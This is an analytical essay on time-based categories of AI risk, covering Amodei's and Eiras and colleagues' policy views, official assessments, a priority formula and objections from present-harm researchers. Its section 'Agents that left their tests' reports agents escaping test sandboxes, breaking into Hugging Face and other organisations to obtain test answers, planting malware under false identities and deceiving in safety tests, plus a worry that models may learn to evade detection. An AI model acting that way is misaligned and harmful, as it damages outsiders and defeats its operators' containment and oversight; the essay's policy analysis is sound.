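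Reasoning models look in many ways like scaled-up versions of existing technology. They still use transformers, and Eiras and colleagues had already described reinforcement learning as a way to fit models to people's preferences. To build reasoning models, developers applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers and used far more computing power for it.

But progress does seem to have sped up. The values in the table imply that task lengths doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. The second figure could be anywhere from two to five months because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so noisy. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on an index combining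 many tests rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

April 2024 was eight months before o1's release, so reasoning models can't easily explain the start of this acceleration. But the date is an estimate from scattered data and may be off by several months.

Eiras and colleagues defined the mid term by a predictable path, but forecasters didn't fully predict the gains in AI capabilities. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest task length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

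METR's study of Anthropic is another reason to doubt that this is ordinary scaling. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

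If that is right, AI has begun to help produce the advances that Eiras and colleagues were waiting for. But people still direct the work, and METR warned that its estimate of 80% was very uncertain. It also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. The redactions make all of this hard for outsiders to assess. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

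Reinforcement learning also explains why progress has been so uneven. It works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and programming. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a form that software can check. If the proof holds up, a model from the same generation as those that couldn't design a useful test for METR has helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

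The answer therefore depends on the version of the paper. The conference paper requires an advance that brings dramatically greater capabilities, and the models of 2026 probably meet that standard. The method behind reasoning models is new enough to count as an advance, even though their basic design is old. The longer version also assumes AGI, and the evidence that current models qualify as AGI is weaker. They perform very well on many cognitive tasks, but their failures of judgment are too common for their abilities to count as general in the ordinary sense. Someone who reads "a wide range" generously could still disagree.

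### Agents that left their tests

Amodei defines the long term as beginning when AI systems become autonomous enough to be hard to control. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that this has happened.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face. Gold reports that OpenAI was testing how well its new models could hack in an environment it had meant to seal off. Without human direction, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers to the test. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

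Within days, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI revealed more cases, both on the same day, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). In one, an agent used false identities to plant malicious software, and in another, an agent broke into a real website. The institute had tested agents that ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

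These were failures of control in an ordinary sense, because the agents harmed outsiders by doing things their operators had neither asked for nor allowed. The failures also meet the looser definition of loss of control, since the developers couldn't reliably predict or steer their agents.

These events fall well short of the stricter definition, which covers only irrecoverable or extremely costly cases. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity in July, and the company stopped the agents. The two companies then worked together to fix the flaws. There was a victim, but no lasting loss of human control over the systems.

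OpenAI had also switched off the normal safety restrictions to measure the models' full hacking ability, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. It is better evidence about containment, since OpenAI had relied on the sealed environment to make the test safe.

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. It found no sign of a plan to take power or escape human control for good, the usual aim in stories about rogue AI. But an agent that breaks into another company to improve a test score might do the same to meet a sales target. With enough ability and a badly chosen goal, it could cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

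The attack is also awkward for both sides of the debate about openness. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that secrecy was not the answer and that defenders everywhere needed more powerful models, especially open ones. His frustration is understandable, since his company had been the victim of a closed model. But OpenAI could end the attack because it controlled the agents. It could not have done so if a stranger had been running them on a downloaded model.

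According to The Decoder, METR took some comfort from how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was, reasoning that people would also notice more serious misbehaviour. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A year without incidents would therefore be hard to interpret unless researchers could check a model's intentions by some means other than watching what it does.

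## How a category becomes a priority in risk assessment

When agents escaped their tests in 2026, a mild form of loss of control went from being a long-term risk to a present one. Knowing this helps a government predict when to expect trouble, but not decide how much money or attention the trouble deserves. If officials expected both a wave of text messages about fake parking fines and an attack on a large city's water supply next spring, they would not give the two equal priority.

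To set priorities, people who sort risks by time have to consider more than when each risk might occur. Amodei also considered severity, and concluded that Congress should require safety tests for powerful models. Eiras and colleagues concluded that legislators should not restrict open development after also comparing the risks of open and closed models.

### Imminence and severity

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that Amodei told the Senate the medium term posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He rated the misuse of biology high on both, although bias and propaganda were more imminent and extinction would be more severe.

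In his written testimony, Amodei also explained why he spent less time on the other two categories. Short-term risks were in the news every day, Congress was already considering proposals about them, and much of Anthropic's research applied to them directly. He called these risks "certainly important", so he seems to have thought that another warning would add little. Long-term risks seemed to him too abstract to tackle directly, so he suggested using nearer ones as practice.

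Amodei described a "substantial" risk that AI would soon fill in every missing step of a biological attack, but he gave no probability. A 2% chance and a 40% chance might both alarm a senator, but they would justify very different amounts of spending.

He recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He also recommended that Congress require new models to pass safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and before release. His third recommendation was that Congress fund research on how to test models, because developers couldn't easily find out what bad behaviour a system was capable of without releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, oversee this work.

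The ranking matters most in the second recommendation. Amodei wanted national security risks such as biological misuse to have "top priority in testing", but the same tests could also cover bias and privacy and measure whether an autonomous system could escape control. His ranking therefore determined what to test first but excluded none of the three categories. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Securing the supply chain was partly meant to make the delay possible, by giving the country "breathing room" to impose standards without losing its lead.

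Work on one risk is practice for another only if the skills carry over. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. Institutions are more likely to carry over. If inspectors had the legal power to halt a model's release over biological risks, they could also use it for risks from autonomy, once somebody had worked out what to measure.

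### Marginal risk

Eiras and colleagues were concerned mainly with how much risk an open release adds, compared with a world in which companies keep their models closed. The risk that a system or a release adds beyond what existed without it is usually called marginal risk.

Eiras and colleagues thought this difference was small because users can get around closed models' safeguards through prompting, and hackers can steal the models. Some customers also run closed models on their own machines, where the developer may be unable to withdraw them. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of the company's models. They conceded that closed models typically do better in safety studies and that nobody can recall an open model. But they judged that the benefits of openness, such as cheaper access, more research, and models that people can adapt to languages that large companies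 neglect, "significantly outweigh" the marginal risks.

They favoured laws against the improper use of generative AI and opposed restrictions on developing open models. They thought developers should not be liable when other people misuse a model, provided the model as built doesn't encourage misuse. They made an exception for developers who know or have reason to suspect that the training data they obtain or the models they produce are illegal. They wanted most other precautions to stay voluntary, and recommended that developers publish the training data, test for safety, document what the model is for, and consult the people it may affect, including about whether to build it at all. They also accepted that some harms could not be prevented and wanted society to support the victims.

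Eiras and colleagues recommend openness in the near, mid and long term, so a breakthrough that moved AI from one stage to the next would not change their policy. The time categories affect only their reasons. In the earlier stages they rely on the small marginal risk, and in the long term mainly on alignment research and the balance of power.

Laws on use suit some harms much better than others. A court can fine a scammer and order him to repay his victims, which may deter other scammers, but fines and repayment do little after a pandemic. Eiras and colleagues themselves argue that regulating closed developers may not stop malicious actors, who ignore regulation. These actors would also ignore laws on use.

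Both policies also suited people with a stake in them. Amodei's company sells closed models and already had a testing programme. Meta, which releases open models, provided travel grants for Eiras and colleagues and organised the workshop where their work began, though they state that Meta had no editorial input. These interests are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but they don't make either wrong.

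### The value of acting now

The two approaches are easier to compare with a simple formula:

value of acting now = P × S × A × D

P is the probability that the harm happens, and S is the damage if it does. A is the share of that damage that action now would prevent and later action could not. D is a discount for delay, which equals 1 for a harm today and shrinks the further away the harm is. For a harm t years away and a yearly discount rate r, D = 1/(1 + r)^t.

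A is the least familiar of the four. If a town expects a flood in ten years and needs two years to build a sea wall, it loses almost nothing by waiting a year, however bad the flood would be. If the wall takes ten years to build, the town has to start at once.

The next table uses invented numbers to describe a frequent, moderate harm (a wave of AI-assisted scams) and a rare, extreme one (an AI-assisted pandemic). The government can act now or wait three years for its next chance.

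| | Scam wave | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (P) | 90% | 1% |
| Damage (S), in arbitrary units | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that only action now can prevent (A) | 20% | 30% |
| Years until the harm | 1 | 10 |

The scams will be over before the government's next chance to act, so waiting would lose all the benefit of acting now. For the pandemic, suppose the vaccine factories and air filters needed take nine years to build. If the government starts now, it will finish a year early, but if it waits three years, it will finish two years late.

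Without a discount, acting now is worth 180 units against the scams (0.9 × 1,000 × 0.2) and 300 against the pandemic (0.01 × 100,000 × 0.3). Which risk ranks first depends on the discount rate and on how long the remedy takes.

| Assumptions | Scam wave | Pandemic | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% discount, nine-year pandemic remedy | 175 | 223 | Pandemic |
| 7% discount, nine-year pandemic remedy | 168 | 153 | Scam wave |
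| 3% discount, four-year pandemic remedy | 175 | 15 | Scam wave |

With the nine-year remedy, the order reverses at a discount rate of about 5.8%. With the four-year remedy, the government could start in three years and still finish in year seven. In that row, A falls from 30% to 2%, which allows for the chance that the pandemic comes early.

Discounting makes sense for money, because a government can invest what it doesn't spend, but it is much harder to defend for lives. At a rate of 7% a year, a thousand deaths ten years from now count for about as much as 508 today. Someone who thinks every life counts equally, as many of Baum's futurists did, would set the rate for deaths at zero and put the pandemic first whenever the remedy is slow.

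Uncertainty about the probability can matter even more. If the pandemic had a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the value of acting now would fall from 223 to 22 at a 3% discount rate, far below the value for the scams. Few people could claim to know the chance of such an event to within a factor of ten. Better evidence about probability may therefore change the ranking of the risks more than debate about discount rates.

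The date of a harm affects both A and D in the formula. If there is any discount, a nearer date always raises D, but it can raise or lower A. A rises when the harm may be too close for action to wait, but falls to zero if the harm is so close that there is no time left to act.

Amodei's case for the medium term is strongest on A. If a severe harm is two or three years away and Congress needs about that long to set up a testing system, waiting for the next Congress will be too late. His advice about the long term also makes sense on A. A law against rogue AI, written in 2023 by people who didn't know what to prohibit, would have prevented little, but a working inspectorate might make later laws more effective.

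A also accounts for marginal risk. Suppose blocking one open release would reduce the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 0.9%. That would prevent a tenth of the expected damage, so A could be at most 10%. At a 3% discount rate, blocking the release would be worth 74 units, less than acting against the scams, and officials would still have to subtract the release's benefits. Eiras and colleagues reason similarly.

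Judging each release only by the risk it adds can miss the total risk from a series of releases. If ten releases each add a tenth of a percentage point, officials who judge them one at a time may approve all ten, even though together they add a full point. The baseline can also shift, since each approved model becomes part of what the next one is compared with.

The formula leaves out the cost of acting, which officials would have to weigh against the benefit. It also treats the two harms as separate, although one measure can help with both, as Amodei hoped his tests would.

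### Official assessments that use time

Three official or widely read assessments use time in different ways. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* came out in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers every kind of global risk and lists AI as one of 33 entries. NIST wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI for organisations, under an order from President Biden.

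| | UK government | World Economic Forum | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Government, using research, intelligence assessments and expert views | 1,302 people from business, government, academia and civil society | NIST staff and guest researchers, with a public working group |
| Method | Judgements in words, with a scale that gives each word a percentage | For 2026, each person picked one risk; for two and ten years, they scored severity from 1 to 7 | Public consultation and a review of existing evidence |
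| Use of time | One cut-off, 2025 | Outlooks for 2026, 2028 and 2036 | Whether a harm arrives abruptly or over a long period |
| Ranked highest | Digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images | Conflict by economic means in 2026 and 2028, extreme weather in 2036 | Nothing; the 12 risks are in alphabetical order |
| Decision it fed | Discussion at the summit | No specific decision; general planning | Organisations' own choices, under voluntary guidance |

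British officials chose a short horizon because they found the technology's effects hard to assess. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, their assessment was one part of a three-part report, and the Government Office for Science covered future risks in another part. No single ranking therefore included both short-term and long-term risks. The officials could say that fraud was a bigger problem than AI-assisted weapons up to 2025, but not whether a minister should spend additional money on fraud or on preparing for 2035.

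They also wrote of "the next 18 months", which is less time than a major law usually takes. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Eiras and colleagues expected it to be fully in force by 2026. An 18-month ranking is more useful for things a government can do quickly, such as warning the public or moving police officers to a new unit. Britain wasn't planning a quick law anyway. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* reported at the time that the government would not "rush to regulate". The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the report's main discussion paper, carries a notice that it does not represent government policy.

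In the World Economic Forum's survey, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 8th for 2026, 30th for 2028 and 5th for 2036. These rankings are puzzling because, taken literally, they mean AI would be a serious problem this year, a minor one in two years and a serious one again in ten.

Much of the dip probably comes from differences between the questions. For 2026, the Forum asked each person to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis. Only 4% chose AI, or roughly 50 people, but with votes spread over 33 risks, that was enough for 8th place. For the two later periods, the Forum averaged everyone's severity scores, so a small group of worried people had much less influence. The Forum also asked about likelihood for 2026, but only about severity for the later periods.

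The Forum also suggests that AI may rank low for 2028 because respondents see its harms as distant or count them under more familiar risks. Misinformation ranks 2nd for that year and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI contributes to both. If the Forum had counted AI-made misinformation and AI-assisted hacking under AI, AI might have ranked far higher even if respondents' views of the danger were the same.

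The seven-point scale is a bigger problem for extreme risks. A person who thinks one risk is a thousand times worse than another can score them no further apart than 7 and 1. In the worked example, the pandemic comes first only because it does a hundred times as much damage as the scams, and this scale would hide most of that difference.

The Forum says its three time frames are meant to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. To do that, decision-makers would need to know what they would lose by waiting. The closest survey question asked which kinds of action, such as treaties or national regulation, had the most potential to reduce the most severe risks over ten years. But a treaty could score highly on that question without being urgent, if it would work equally well whether talks began in 2026 or 2031.

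NIST uses "time scale" to mean how a harm unfolds, separately from when it begins. In its examples, the spread of harmful deepfake images may cause emotional harm that is immediate, prolonged or both, and disinformation may weaken trust in public institutions over many years. This definition covers the slow effects of existing systems, which Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the usual labels leave out.

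NIST suggests that organisations may want to allocate resources by the severity and likelihood of harm. It defines risk as a combination of the two, so its guidance comes close to multiplying probability by severity. NIST says little about delay or lead time, so an organisation would have to add these itself.

NIST also included only risks that already had some evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* noted this focus on current risks. The rule makes sense for a hospital choosing a chatbot, because the hospital can't do much about superhuman AI. But a lack of evidence for a risk doesn't mean its probability is low, and anyone who used the list to set national priorities would in effect give the missing risks a probability of zero.

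The rule is also less strict than it sounds. NIST's list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the studies NIST cites found that the chatbots of the time gave little more help than a search engine. Researchers had tested for that danger, which may have been enough to qualify it. By the same reasoning, loss of control might qualify for a new edition, since agents have now broken out of several tests.

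### How the British judgements turned out

The British assessment is the easiest of the three to score because many of its judgements include a probability and a deadline. The deadline is slightly unclear, because eighteen months from October 2023 is April 2025, but "by 2025" could mean the end of that year. The table uses the end of 2025, which gives the predicted changes more time to happen.

| Judgement | Stated likelihood | Evidence by the end of 2025 | Score |
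|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress will slow | Unlikely (25–35%) | Epoch AI's index of test scores rose faster after April 2024 | Right to doubt it |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | AI did most of one espionage operation, but people chose the targets and checked its work | Right to doubt it, but close |
| Less skilled attackers will do things they couldn't do before | Almost certain (95–100%) | Apps let anyone make fake nudes; the hackers in the espionage case had a state behind them | Right for images, unproven for hacking |
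| Physical supply chains will still hinder terrorists who use AI for sophisticated attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | Most novices failed in a laboratory trial that supplied the materials, so it didn't test this | Unsettled |
| Digital risks will be the likeliest and have the highest impact | No percentage | Image abuse and AI-assisted hacking both had real victims | Probably right |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | No percentage | Nobody had shown an effect on politics of similar size | Not shown |

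This is a good record, but some of the successes are less impressive than they look. Someone who gave full automation of hacking a 5% chance would also have been right, and would score better than the officials under the usual rules for grading forecasts. The officials' 25–35% still looks wiser, given how much of the espionage operation Claude carried out. Only four of the six judgements came with a percentage, too few to show whether the officials' percentages were accurate in general.

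The judgement about digital risks matters most because it set the order of priority. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the areas of growing concern in the 2026 edition of that review, and two of the three are digital. But concern isn't a measure of damage, and the British officials never said how they would compare the impact of, for example, a million fake images with that of one large data theft.

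Some of their other statements are almost impossible to score. They wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, but "could" is consistent with any result, and they didn't say how large a proportion would count. They also wrote that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. Fraud, hacking and sexual abuse fit that claim, but almost any new harm resembles an old one if described broadly enough.

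The clearest omission is people in distress. The officials' definition of safety included the population's "wellbeing", but none of their six most significant risks involved a suicidal person confiding in a chatbot. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 suggest that more than a million people a week may have been doing this. The officials wrote that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly emerge", but this one wasn't especially hard to anticipate. In 2024, the year after the British assessment, Eiras and colleagues named harmful advice to vulnerable people as one of their two main safety risks.

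## Objections from researchers who study present harms

Britain's AI summit in November 2023 disappointed many researchers who study the damage AI already does. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the summit and the G7's talks on AI put speculative catastrophes ahead of documented harms. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models, many of them about bias and discrimination, so officials had plenty of evidence to discuss.

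Complaints from researchers who study present harms usually combine objections about evidence, money, the wording of the categories, and blame. Each objection needs a separate answer, because a study that refutes one may be irrelevant to the others.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, has published a detailed recent version of this objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. They object to a debate in which AGI becomes the sole focus, not to sorting risks by time, which they do themselves with one more category than Amodei used. They attribute the focus on AGI partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through evidence and impartial calculation, and to longtermism, which they define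 as the view that far-future effects should dominate today's decisions.

### Speculation beside documented harm

Researchers can survey victims of fake nudes, while the case for extinction risk rests on argument. A list that sorts risks by time can place the two in neighbouring columns, and someone who reads it quickly may assume that equally good evidence supports both.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a blunt early version of this objection in February 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no path from the software of the time to software that might "turn evil". He didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, which might kill people one day but which nobody could do anything useful about yet. He thought it might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and worried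 more about machines displacing workers. He repeated the comparison at a conference the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

Ng's main point was that early action is useless, even against a real danger, if nobody knows how to work on the problem. But his timetable now looks far too long for the milder forms of the problem. Only eleven years after he spoke, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gave researchers something specific to study. Those agents didn't need to be evil or conscious, the possibilities he had dismissed.

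Loi and colleagues object to calculations that weigh long-term AI risks against present harms. Estimates of when AGI will arrive come from asking experts about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which a gambler can learn from repeated tosses. If an analyst then multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future generations, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. Loi and colleagues think the calculation also pushes aside human rights, which in their view a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh.

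Researchers who study present harms are right to object to treating the stakes as infinite. If the damage is infinite, a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a trillion give the same expected loss, so no evidence about the probability can change the ranking. A government should reject any method with that property. But the problem disappears if the analyst counts only people now alive. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, and the accuracy of the 0.1% then matters a great deal. Expert guesses are a poor way to estimate that chance, but a government that ignores them still has to act on some assumed probability.

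Loi and colleagues also rely on an untested forecast. They suggest that violations of human rights could erode democracy and leave societies unable to coordinate against threats to their survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They may be right, but no repeated trials support that comparison either, and they accept that part of their argument needs empirical research.

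CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, criticises longtermists for using a discount rate of zero and concludes that their approach requires policymakers to put the worst case above everything else. That conclusion doesn't follow. In the invented comparison between a wave of scams and a pandemic, the scams would come first even at a rate of zero if the pandemic remedy took only four years to build, because officials could safely wait to start on it.

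CEPS also defends discounting as a way to allow for the chance that a predicted harm never happens. A probability estimate already allows for that chance, so an analyst who used both would count the same doubt twice. CEPS is more persuasive when it argues that longtermists consider too few dangers. Climate change and pandemics also threaten future people, AI might help with both, and future people will want more than survival.

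The strength of the evidence does vary enormously from harm to harm, but the time categories are a poor guide to it. The long-term category includes extinction, but it now also includes an actual break-in by AI agents. Millions of sexualized images fall in the near-term category, along with the fear that chatbots will swing elections, which nobody has shown they do. Adding a column for the strength of the evidence would answer this objection better than deleting the long-term category.

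### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Kate Crawford complained in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article of June 2016, that warnings about superhuman machines had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while sexism and racism were already present in the algorithms that classify people. She suggested this was because the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men. For them, she wrote, the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but people who already faced bias had more immediate threats.

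Crawford's explanation strengthens the objection because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. People notice the dangers that could affect them, so someone whom police software will never flag may sincerely fear a superintelligence more. Warnings about superintelligence also compete for limited research funding and attention, a point made by the AI researcher Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher (2023) cite in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*.

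But even if attention is limited, attention to extinction doesn't necessarily come at the expense of present harms. A story about extinction might displace one about football, or make readers more curious about AI in general. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the distraction argument and questions each step. According to one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. However, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily leave people with less time for present harms.

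### Tests on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, all on one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits), while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

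Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. If distant risks distract people from immediate ones, participants who read about existential risk should rate immediate risks lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups. The adjusted p-value allows for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

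| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

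Only a rise in concern about immediate risks clearly passes the test. The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is a problem for Hoes and Gilardi, because the distraction claim predicts such a drop and the result barely missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and it showed a slight rise instead. A rough calculation from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 gives a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as 0.42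 is unlikely.

Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. The comparison in the table doesn't capture that tradeoff because the control group read no headlines. An experiment with five headlines also can't show the effect of years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

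Governments and donors may neglect present harms even if the public remains concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

### Laws and money

The evidence that fear of extinction distracts lawmakers is mixed. CEPS notes that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen alluded to human extinction in a major speech in 2023, but that the idea does not appear in the EU's AI Act. It praises EU regulators for resisting the alarm, which seems inconsistent with the title of its commentary. But the act is weak evidence against distraction, because the EU proposed it in 2021 and much of its approach predated the alarm. In Britain, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not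 distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The summit offers better support for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned misuse, sudden advances in capability, or loss of control, and only one covered effects on society such as bias and damage to elections. The organisers argued that other international and national bodies were already working on these. But the British government was also in no rush to regulate AI at home. Distant risks may have distracted it, or it may simply not have wanted to regulate.

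The best-known argument that work on immediate and longer-term AI safety doesn't compete for money predates ChatGPT. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) conceded that the two compete for media coverage, and said she would be very happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether. But she thought funding was "more like two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because donors who cared about advanced AI were unlikely to pay for safety work that didn't apply to it. She thought the same was true of talent, since a person motivated by social justice is more likely to choose to work on algorithmic bias anyway. The article appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks and has an interest in this conclusion.

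Newer figures suggest that both pools of funding have grown. In October 2025, ten American foundations launched a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, work and education, an average of $100 million a year (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*). The programme's first pooled grants came to more than $18 million and included money for 12 organisations, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

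Work on catastrophic risk has grown quickly too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures from AI safety funders and warns that many are guesses based on public information. It reports that Longview, which directs donors' money, gave out over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to donate $100 million in 2026, as much as the ten foundations' programme will spend in an average year. Outsiders can't calculate a reliable total because Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, doesn't publish all its grants.

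These figures make it hard to argue that funding for work on present harms has disappeared. They can't show how much those organisations would have received if fewer people had worried about extinction. Work on present harms could also be getting a shrinking share of a growing total.

Krakovna's argument works best for private donors with settled interests. A government department or a company has one budget for AI safety, so money for one project is more likely to come from another. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found fewer research-focused openings on societal impacts. Job advertisements are the right place to look for such competition, though this was an informal check at one point in time. Krakovna also described the field of advanced AI safety as very small. That was a reason to expect little competition for staff in 2018,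 but it is a much weaker reason now.

Some harms may be neglected mainly for reasons other than timing. *Brainrot* (2026) maps the safety topics that AI companies and technical researchers have prioritised, and finds that discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start of generative AI's development. Its title names deskilling, the loss of people's own abilities, and addiction as overlooked risks. Both can happen with today's chatbots. Companies may find it easier to work on harms that embarrass them than on harms that come from heavy use of their products.

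### How long a "near-term" harm lasts

"Short-term" usually describes things that end soon, such as a short-term loan, but Amodei used it for risks that are already here or about to be. An official who takes the word in its usual sense could conclude that bias and surveillance will pass, perhaps with the next generation of models. But a person may lose their job after a court wrongly refuses them bail on a program's advice, and a police force that has reorganised its patrols around a camera network won't easily give it up.

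*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more serious version of this complaint, warning that racist predictive policing, or software that holds down gig workers' pay to raise a platform's profits, could continue under the label of "safe AI". If a company designed the software to lower wages, the software is working properly when wages fall, so waiting for better technology would make the harm worse.

Mistaking a lasting harm for a brief one can greatly distort priorities. Suppose a biased system does 100 units of damage every year for 30 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the total damage has a present value of about 1,960 units. An analyst who assumed the damage would end after a year would count only 97, about a twentieth as much. Removing the system may also get harder once other decisions depend on it, which is another reason to act early. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*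 (2022) proposes that the effects could even bear on humanity's survival.

It is unclear how often officials make this mistake. Recording separately how long a harm takes to unfold, as NIST does, would prevent the confusion with little extra work. Replacing "short-term" with "present" would also help.

### Who is responsible

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply (DAIR, 2023) from the researchers whose influential paper *Stochastic Parrots* had described the dangers of language models. They objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" and argued that such language shifts responsibility from the companies that build AI to the software itself. They wanted companies to disclose their training data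 and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

Reporting on the Hugging Face attack shows what they meant. In Gold's headline, an OpenAI test model "escaped" and broke into a company's servers. A headline could just as accurately have said that OpenAI had switched off its models' safety restrictions, tested their hacking skills in a leaky environment, and failed to contain them. That version is duller, but a regulator reading it would know which company to contact.

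Companies may also gain from talk of extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways, including publicity for a product that sounds immensely powerful, influence over regulators, and relief from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Loi and colleagues add that superintelligence doesn't threaten a company's finances in the near term, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

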